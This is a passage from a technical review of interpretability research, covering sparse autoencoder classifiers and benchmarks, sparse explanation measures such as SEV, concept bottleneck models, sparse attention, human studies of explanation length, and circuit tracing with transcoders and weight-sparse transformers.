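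Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the choices improved results on new data. They did this because, if you try many SAEs, one of them is likely to get a high test score by luck. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAEs. SAEs also gave no average advantage when the training data were scarce or unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, an SAE classifier did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

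In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. The eight chosen features included one for living rooms and one for objects used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were. Using only the top-ranked feature raised the score by 0.024, so the label helped remove a spurious feature. SAE classifiers still generalised worse than the baselines on most such tests.

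These results count against the claim that SAE features are generally a better starting point than raw activations. The features still seem to contain some information about many of the tasks, since classifiers with a few features often came close to the baselines. The 113 tasks were also chosen by researchers and may not match concepts the model has. The paper lists cases in which SAE features did help. In one, researchers used them to find and remove a bias from a classifier. In another, removing features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that each of these studies covers a single example and that not all used strong baselines.

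### What the benchmarks can detect

By late 2026, much of the disagreement was about whether the usual tests could detect good features. Chanin checked the tests in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks, by running them several times on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and applying them to artificial data with known features.

Two tests based on removing features did badly. Their scores often fell as an SAE trained for longer, and one of them rated a perfect dictionary of the true features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Probing was more reliable. On artificial data, its scores rose with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features that the SAEs had room to learn. But when probes could use 16 SAE features to detect a single true feature, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although the average match between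 directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check interpretability or causal editing on artificial data, because artificial features have no meaning in words.

The repeated runs also help in judging the frozen controls. Chanin estimates that in single runs of the probing test with one feature, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and its best control was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but theirs was still close to the limit. For interpretability, Chanin's threshold is 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 suggests a small but real advantage for training. However, these figures come from one SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability only once. SAEBench's probing test based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues has a threshold of only 0.004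 with one feature, so repeating the comparison with it would give a clearer answer.

Most tests also give every feature the same weight, which can hide problems in the features that matter most for an explanation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured a feature's dominance, the share of the total activation it contributes on an input. Across SAEs with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active features contributed a median of 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs more than 30%. If ten features with that larger share were unreadable in an SAE with 10,000 features, 99.9% of its features could still be readable, but the labels would leave nearly a third of the activation on a typical token unexplained. Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant features were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates of one another.

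## Short explanations from models that are not sparse

The explanation of a single decision can be long even if the model uses its features and people understand their labels. For example, suppose two linear classifiers output "yes" when their score is above zero. The first takes a sparse code as input. For one text, five positions are active and add 0.4 each, and a constant of −1.8 (the bias) brings the score to 0.2. With only four of these positions active and all others set to zero, the score is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, so a "yes" requires all five.

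The second classifier uses a dense code with 299 positions. One position adds 3.0, the other 298 alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, and the bias is −1. The large position alone gives 3.0 − 1 = 2.0, and adding only the 149 negative contributions would still leave 2.0 − 1.49 = 0.51, so the large position is enough for a yes. The dense code therefore gives the shorter explanation.

However, a one-item explanation helps only if the item has a meaning. If the decisive position is a raw dimension whose top words are "mining", "footballer" and "laps", naming it does not help a reader. One-item explanations are also always available for a linear classifier. Its score is w·x + b, and one can rotate the axes so that the first one points along w. Only the first position then affects the score, so it explains every decision. But that position is the score shifted and rescaled, so citing it amounts to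 saying that the text got a yes because its score was high.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun and colleagues define their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) by comparing a case with a reference. The reference is typically an artificial case with the average value of each numerical feature and the most common value of each category, and the model must give it the opposite prediction. SEV has two versions:

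- SEV+ starts from the reference. It is the smallest number of features that one must set to the case's values to get the case's prediction.
- SEV− starts from the case. It is the smallest number of features that one must set to the reference's values to lose that prediction.

In the first classifier above, SEV+ is 5 but SEV− is 1, because removing any of the five positions turns the yes into a no. In the second, both are 1. Sun and colleagues give a loan example in which the two differ the other way round:

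| | Housing | Loan | Education | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | bachelor's degree | low |
| Reference with the applicant's loan | mortgage | over $10,000 | bachelor's degree | high |
| Applicant | rents | over $10,000 | high school | high |
| Applicant with the reference's loan | rents | $5,000–10,000 | high school | high |
| Applicant with the reference's loan and housing | mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | high school | low |

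SEV+ is 1, since the large loan is enough to make the reference customer a high risk. SEV− is 2, since a smaller loan alone doesn't make the applicant a low risk.

There are 2^p combinations of p features, but the search starts with single features and stops at the first success, so it usually takes milliseconds. Many ordinary models already have low SEV values. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the average SEV+ of logistic regression, a neural network and boosted decision trees was between 1.00 and 1.10, and the average SEV− was between 1.29 and 1.74.

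The clearest evidence that short explanations don't require a sparse model comes from census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Sun and colleagues trained logistic regression in several ways:

| Training | Coefficients equal to zero | Mean SEV+ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| L2 penalty | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Loss for short explanations | 0% | 1.00 |

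The L1 model used only 13 of 107 inputs, yet its explanations were about twice as long as those of a model that used all of them. Both models were about 85% accurate. Sun and colleagues tried two losses that encourage short explanations, and both reached an explanation length of 1.00 here. The test figures in their appendix are slightly higher, at 1.10 and 1.01.

For each person with a positive prediction, one of these losses uses the highest probability that the reference can reach when one of its values is replaced with that person's. Training raises this probability until it crosses the threshold of 0.5. Another term penalises the model if the reference's own probability rises above a limit such as 0.45. Training can therefore lower the loss by giving single features more weight or by moving the reference close to the threshold. At a probability of 0.45, the reference's log-odds are −0.2,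 so any feature that adds more than 0.2 gives a complete one-item explanation. Such an explanation is correct, but many other features might have worked equally well. An SEV+ of 1.00 can therefore be partly due to a reference that is close to the threshold.

### How the reference changes the explanation

Sun and colleagues consider SEV most relevant for tables in which each column has a meaning, such as age or debt. SEV is harder to apply to embeddings, partly because of the reference. In a sparse code, a vector of zeros is a natural reference because it means that no feature is present, but the average value of a raw dense dimension has no such meaning.

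Replacing values one at a time can also create impossible cases. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun and colleagues imagine a 21-year-old whose loan application would succeed if their credit history were 15 years long instead of 3. The explanation has one item and is true of the model, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at age six.

Their remedy is to use several references. They group the cases with the opposite prediction into clusters and compare each person with the centre of the nearest one. They can also shift a reference slightly if this shortens the explanation. For decision trees, every leaf with the opposite prediction serves as a reference. The choice matters, as one applicant for a home-equity loan shows:

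| Reference | Features changed |
|---|---|
| One average for everyone | 3 |
| Centre of the nearest cluster | 3 |
| Slightly shifted reference | 2 |
| Leaves of a decision tree | 1 |

With the single average, one of the three changes lowers the applicant's debt from 117% of the credit limit to 22%. With the decision tree, the only change raises the share of accounts without late payments from 90% to 100%. The tree is a different kind of model, so the result in the last row is not due to the reference alone.

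Brevity and realism can conflict. A distant reference tends to give shorter explanations, probably because its values are more extreme and each one moves the score further. To make an explanation more credible, the method can keep changing features after the prediction has flipped, until the result resembles a common type of case, but this adds features to the explanation that the flip did not require. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when to stop is hard, and that ruling out impossible combinations requires knowing how the features cause one another.

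### Sparse final layers on dense features

Many networks end with a linear layer that computes each class's score as a weighted sum of learned features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the dense features as they were and replaced only this layer with a sparse one. For the weights β they used the elastic net penalty,

λ ( ½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁ ),

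where α sets the balance between L2 and L1. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 20 of the network's 2,048 features per class were enough for nearly the same accuracy. An explanation of why the model preferred one class to another may need the features of both.

One might instead keep the dense layer and cite only its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested this by running each layer with only its top features, then with only the rest. The table gives the accuracy in percent, where the top features number five for film reviews and ten for the image tasks.

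| Task | Layer | All features | Top features only | Remaining features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Film reviews | sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| ImageNet | dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Ten types of place | dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Ten types of place | sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

With only its five largest weights, the dense layer classifies film reviews barely better than guessing, which scores about 50%, so a list of those weights would misrepresent how the layer works. For classifying types of place, the layer's top ten features are enough, but the remaining features do almost as well without them, so a short list would be only one of several possible explanations. The sparse layer's top features are both sufficient and necessary for most of its accuracy.

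Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict what the image model would do. Mechanical Turk workers saw pictures illustrating five of the features for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight, and chose which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

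Strictly speaking, these explanations describe a new model, since the sparse layer replaces the original layer. Some findings also apply to the original model. In the sparse layer of a model that flags toxic comments, words for religions and other identities counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments caused the sparse model to classify them as non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The original model classified the same comments as non-toxic in 62.2% of cases, so it had the same flaw to a lesser degree.

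### Counting the concepts behind a decision

The features in a sparse final layer still have to be interpreted. A concept bottleneck model is designed to avoid this by first predicting named concepts, such as "striped" or "feathers", and then computing its decision from those predictions alone.

The concept names can still be misleading. According to *VLG-CBM* (2024), even a bottleneck with random weights can reach high accuracy if it has enough concepts. Many concept scores together can contain information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names. Researchers call this information leakage. *VLG-CBM* reduces it by limiting the number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts the final layer uses for a class. This sparsity also makes the explanation shorter.

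A count per class can differ greatly from a count per decision. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore count how many concepts it takes to cover a set share of one decision, such as 95%. If one measures contributions by absolute size, the sparse classifier from the opening example needs all five positions to reach 95%. In the dense classifier, the large position accounts for 3.0 of a total of 5.98, so reaching 95% takes another 269 positions. This measure therefore gives 270 items for a decision that has one item by SEV, because SEV counts only the items that settle the outcome, and this measure also includes many small contributions that cancel out.

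A model can also choose its concepts separately for each image. The model in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) used an average of 21 concepts per ImageNet image, or 0.7% of those available, and was less accurate than a version without this selection. Allowing more concepts per image closed the gap.

SAEs can supply the concepts. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained one on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They named each feature after whichever of 20,000 words had the CLIP vector closest to the feature's direction, then trained a sparse classifier on the features. De Santis and colleagues object that such a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature does. They had GPT-4.1 name each SAE feature and then label up to 1,000 images for whether the named concept was present. They trained a new concept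 layer on these labels, which tied each concept to its name. Their models were more accurate than earlier concept models that used equally few concepts per decision. But the new layer may not respond to exactly what the SAE features responded to, so its explanations describe the new model, not the one the SAE was trained on.

An explanation that cites few concepts is no use if those concepts are absent from the image. *Clarity* (2026) therefore takes the harmonic mean of three numbers: the share of concepts that are inactive, the share of active concepts that are correct, and the accuracy of the final decision. The harmonic mean is low if any one of the three is low. With values of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.80, the ordinary mean is 0.69, but the harmonic mean is 0.54.

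The total number of concepts a model uses also matters. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) uses the term "parsimony" for keeping this total small, and treats it as a separate goal from using few concepts per prediction. A model might explain every image with three concepts but draw them from a list of 10,000, so a reader would keep meeting new ones.

### Sparse attention and the words behind it

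An attention layer seems to offer short explanations of decisions about text. It gives each position i a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ of the internal vectors hᵢ at those positions. The usual formula, softmax, never makes a weight exactly zero, but an alternative called sparsemax can. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score, here 0.4, and sets negative results to zero, much as an L1 penalty does. Some researchers hoped that the words with non-zero weights would be the ones that determined the decision.

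*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) found no support for this on three text classification tasks. The problem is that earlier layers mix information from other words into hᵢ, so it does not represent word i alone. In "not good", the vector at "good" may already contain the negation. If attention puts all its weight on that position, the explanation highlights "good", even though "not" determined the classification.

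They measured how evenly the input words influence each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparsemax changed most of them only slightly. Influence on the final output was also spread widely across the words, however sparse the attention was.

Meister and colleagues go further and argue that sparser attention spreads the influence of the input words even more. However, they report only negative correlations, between −0.41 and −0.94, between the spread of influence and a setting whose higher values make attention sparser. As labelled, these correlations mean that influence becomes more concentrated as attention becomes sparser, so either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong. Their other evidence is that attention weights agreed less with standard measures of word importance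 as attention became sparser. They also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found in 2020 that sparse attention helped their method explain decisions.

Sparse attention is more promising when it acts directly on the input. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial tasks in which only one segment of each input determines the correct class. Their model multiplies the segments themselves by the attention weights, with no mixing beforehand. Training methods that encourage sparse attention made the model focus on the right segment more often.

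In one task with nine segments and three classes, a model classified every input correctly but gave the relevant segment the highest weight only about 67% of the time. It treated the relevant segments of one class as background, but the weighted sum still differed enough between classes to give the right answer. The weights were faithful in that they correctly described what went into the sum, but they were a poor guide to which segment determined the correct class.

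### How people use short explanations

The usual argument for short explanations is that short-term memory is limited, which is also why Guillot and colleagues aimed for about ten active dimensions per word. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites estimates that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, or four or five when the items interact. But readers can look back at a written explanation, so these estimates don't directly show how long it can be.

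Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured the effect of length more directly. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, of whom about 370 passed the practice questions. Participants read sets of rules about which food or medicine suited fictional aliens, so prior knowledge couldn't help them. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing the input would affect its correctness.

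Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each newly defined concept added about six. Over the ranges tested, length added roughly 10 seconds and new concepts about 20. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down more than repeated variables did.

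Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in place instead of defining it separately and referring to it by name. In explanations based on SAE features, five features with unfamiliar meanings may therefore take more effort to understand than a longer list of familiar facts. Participants also tended to answer questions about changed inputs most slowly and least accurately. SEV− explanations are about changed inputs too, so a low SEV− doesn't ensure that people will find them easy to use.

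*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied whether short, transparent models improve people's decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

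People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights, although following it would have improved their estimates. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The extra information probably distracted them, since the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out what was unusual. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments. How well people can predict a model is therefore a poor measure of whether its explanations help them notice its errors.

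### When a short explanation misleads by omission

Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and others of a recommendation system, which separates an explanation's soundness (nothing but the truth) from its completeness (the whole truth). In that study, completeness was important for forming an accurate idea of how the system worked. A short explanation can be sound and still omit what a reader needs.

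*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* measures what a short explanation leaves out by its relevance error, the probability that a random case that matches the original on every cited feature gets a different label. Suppose someone explains the sparse classifier's decision by citing only four of the five active positions. If the fifth is active in 30% of the texts that share those four, and no other position matters, the relevance error is 70%.

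Explanations can become very long if their error must be exactly zero. Suppose that each of the dense classifier's 298 small contributions could be either +0.01 or −0.01. If all were negative, the score would be 3.0 − 1 − 2.98 = −0.98, so citing the large position no longer guarantees a yes. To guarantee it, an explanation would also have to cite 50 positive small contributions, for a total of 51 items. But if the signs are random, the small contributions typically add up to only about 0.17 in size. The chance that they outweigh the score of 2.0 without them is practically zero, so the one-item explanation omits almost nothing that matters.

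In the loan example, by contrast, the omission matters in practice because an applicant who hears only that the loan was too large might apply for a smaller one and still count as a high risk. Renting and a high-school education are together enough for that prediction. The SEV+ explanation is true about why the applicant differs from the reference customer, but it doesn't show what the applicant would have to change.

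Omitting features from explanations can also hide a model's biases, as Sun and colleagues warn. They let users exclude features such as age and sex because people can't change them. When they excluded both on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will commit another crime, 34% of the high-risk predictions had no explanation, because no change to the other features could reverse them. From these missing explanations, a reader can at least tell that the excluded features may matter. After Sun and colleagues retrained the model for short explanations, only 3% had none, and the number of earlier offences became the main explanation for almost everyone.

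Even with a sensible reference, an explanation can hide a defect in the model. On the same data, Sun and colleagues compared SEV with DiCE, another method that looks for changes that would reverse a prediction. For one person, DiCE found that raising the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5 would change the prediction from "will reoffend" to "won't reoffend". Sun and colleagues call this nonsensical and prefer the SEV explanation, which lowers the number of earlier offences from 2 to 1. But the model does make the absurd prediction, and a reader who saw only the SEV explanation would have no reason to suspect it.

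## Making the computation sparse instead of the activations

SAEs for two consecutive layers of a language model may each describe their layer's activation with a few dozen features, but neither describes how the model computes the second activation from the first. If 50 features are active at each layer, each later feature may depend on all 50 earlier ones, which allows 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections. Explaining why a single later feature is active may then require listing 50 earlier features, each of which can have 50 causes of its own in the layer before.

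Ordinary SAE training doesn't keep this number down and can raise it. Take the concepts A and B again, and a layer that copies its input. If both SAEs have one feature for each concept, there are two connections, from A to A and from B to B. Suppose the later SAE instead learns "A only", "B only" and "both", which gives it a lower L0. Each of these three features depends on both A and B, so there are six connections.

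Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the problem to reading a computer program. A programmer can reason about a function with 5 arguments but can hardly reason about one with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name.

### Training features on the model's output

One way to have fewer connections is to need fewer features. An ordinary SAE spends features on anything that lowers the reconstruction error, whether or not it affects the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the predictions instead. They put the SAE's output in place of the activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions p̂ with the model's usual predictions p. The loss is

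KL(p̂, p) + φ‖z‖₁,

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Halfway through GPT-2, they compared three SAEs that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| What the SAE has to preserve | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
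| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and all later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

If both sides of a layer had these L0 values, the number of possible connections would fall from about 4,800 to about 760 when the SAE preserves only the predictions and to about 1,350 when it also preserves later activations.

When an SAE is trained to preserve only the network's predictions, the activations in later layers end up far from their usual values, and a second training run finds quite different features. Evidently many sets of features can produce the same predictions through different computations, and an SAE that changes the network's computation can't explain the original one. Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squared error at every later layer. With this penalty, most later activations stay about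 as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and the features recur between runs.

Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. The method trains roughly for low prediction loss, so its low loss is partly expected. But its features also scored at least as well as ordinary SAE features on automatic interpretability tests, which the training did not target. The method reduces connections only indirectly, and all 1,350 remaining possible connections could still matter.

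### Penalising the connections

Farnik and colleagues put the connections themselves into the loss. They work on the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, whereas attention moves information between tokens. One SAE covers the MLP's input x and another its output y. The strength of the connection from input feature j to output feature i is the slope Jᵢⱼ, which is how much the output feature changes per unit of change in the input feature. The table of all these slopes is called the Jacobian. The loss is

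‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The last term is an L1 penalty on connections. The activations need no penalty, because both are TopK SAEs with k active features.

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for each token. Only the entries between active features matter, though, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 when k is 32, and Farnik and colleagues derived a fast formula for these. On a small Pythia model, training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. The penalty therefore adds less than 10% to the time needed to train two SAEs separately.

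They measured success by the share of the 1,024 slopes above a threshold such as 0.01, because no slope becomes exactly zero. At a moderate λ, far fewer slopes exceeded the threshold than with ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and the features were about as interpretable. A larger λ damaged the reconstruction, almost entirely on the output side.

Connections were much sparser in trained Pythia models than in randomised ones, whereas the automatic label scores of ordinary SAEs had hardly distinguished a large trained model from a randomised one. The penalty also made a larger relative difference in the trained models. The sparse connections therefore partly reflect something the model learned, not only the choice of features.

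A slope describes small changes, so a connection that is flat at the current value could still be steep further away. To check, Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, a large change when the median value is 2.5. The slope predicted the size of the effect almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Many of these pairs presumably have almost no connection, but a short explanation would leave them out, so it matters that they really have no effect.

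The method covers one MLP at a time and leaves out attention. Strongly connected features usually made sense as pairs, but Farnik and colleagues considered interpreting such pairs a hard problem and left it for later.

### Tracing one prediction through a substitute

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic build a substitute for a model's MLPs so that they can follow a computation through the whole model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input. Its wide, sparse middle layer replaces the MLP's neurons. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

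The loss adds up the squared errors at all layers and a penalty for each feature of

λ tanh(c‖w‖a),

where a is the feature's activation, w contains its output directions for all layers, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The penalty therefore comes closer than L1 to counting active features, and it shrinks large activations less. Including the length of w prevents the rescaling trick that NNSE ruled out by limiting the length of its directions.

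The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. When this transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure.

Because the substitute is so often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed quantities, called error nodes, and hold the attention weights at the values they have in the original model. The predictions then match the original model's exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

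With attention fixed, only linear steps remain between features, so the contributions of earlier features to a later one add up. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 towards a later feature contributes 0.6. If two other features contribute 0.5 and −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.3, the later feature receives 1.2 in total. An attribution graph uses these contributions as edges to trace one predicted token back to the words of the prompt.

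For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel paths. Some estimate the size of the sum, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the original model by reversing the sign of the features for the 6. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two parts of the calculation but didn't fully predict the result of changing one.

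### How much the graph leaves unexplained

In Haiku, the largest transcoder had 235 active features per token. A 20-token prompt then has 4,700 active features, and they form roughly 5 million pairs in which one feature comes early enough to influence the other. To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the prediction, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500.

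Their completeness score measures how much of the input to each node comes from known sources. In the numerical example above, the contributions have sizes of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the error node supplies 0.3 of 1.6, or 19%, and the other 81% is accounted for. The score averages this share over the graph, with more weight on influential nodes, and counts removed nodes as errors. For one prompt that calls for an acronym, stronger pruning had these effects:

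| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the input to the important nodes is therefore unexplained. A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. On another prompt, the graph had a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61.

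The gap arises because losses compound along a path. If each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps account for 64% and four for 41%. This probably explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On the same prompt, separate transcoders for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Their graphs have longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps in one example, compared with 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders.

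But the model may not take the shorter path. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. If the original model builds up the concept step by step, the simpler graph is wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this error in a toy model whose workings are known, where the transcoder replaced computations of several steps with sums of single steps that gave the same result.

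The method fails completely on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Fixing the attention weights also hides why the model attends to a particular word. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the crucial step of locating the word that followed the first "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover such steps.

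Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To produce something short enough to read, the researchers group similar features by hand and publish diagrams of the parts they find most interesting. They deliberately do not measure how much of the prediction these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull features, such as one indicating that the prompt is a maths problem.

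All these scores concern the substitute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the graph explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, which is to also penalise differences between the transcoder's slopes and those of the original.

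Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100 would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B. This training may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that an MLP's own neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAE features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. Neurons are also not arbitrary axes, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, and rotating them would change its output. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, however, neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features.

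### Training a model with few weights

If the connections in existing models are too dense, one can also train a model that has few from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers this way on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. This limits the L0 of the weights directly, without a penalty in the loss. They also mildly restricted the activations, so that about a quarter were non-zero.

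They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of neurons and other single channels that can reach a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) when everything else is frozen at its average value. This set is called a circuit, and its size is the number of non-zero weights that connect its parts. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

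The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel in a layer, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Together, these components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they could be doing little else.

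Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on another circuit. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens the average is only 0.05. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

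Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

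### Small circuits that the model does not use

A pruning algorithm that searches for small circuits may find some that play no part in the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a mixed result on the third. Drori then gave the algorithm a nonsense task: continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the algorithm must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

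In another test, the model had to refer back to the first of two people as "him" or "her". The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the complete model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, which shows that they did the task differently from the model.

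Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Freezing nodes at their averages may give more faithful circuits, but it also gave much larger ones, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing only a circuit's nodes severely harms the model on the task. The nodes therefore probably matter, but they could still play a different role in the complete model, as Drori found for several nodes.

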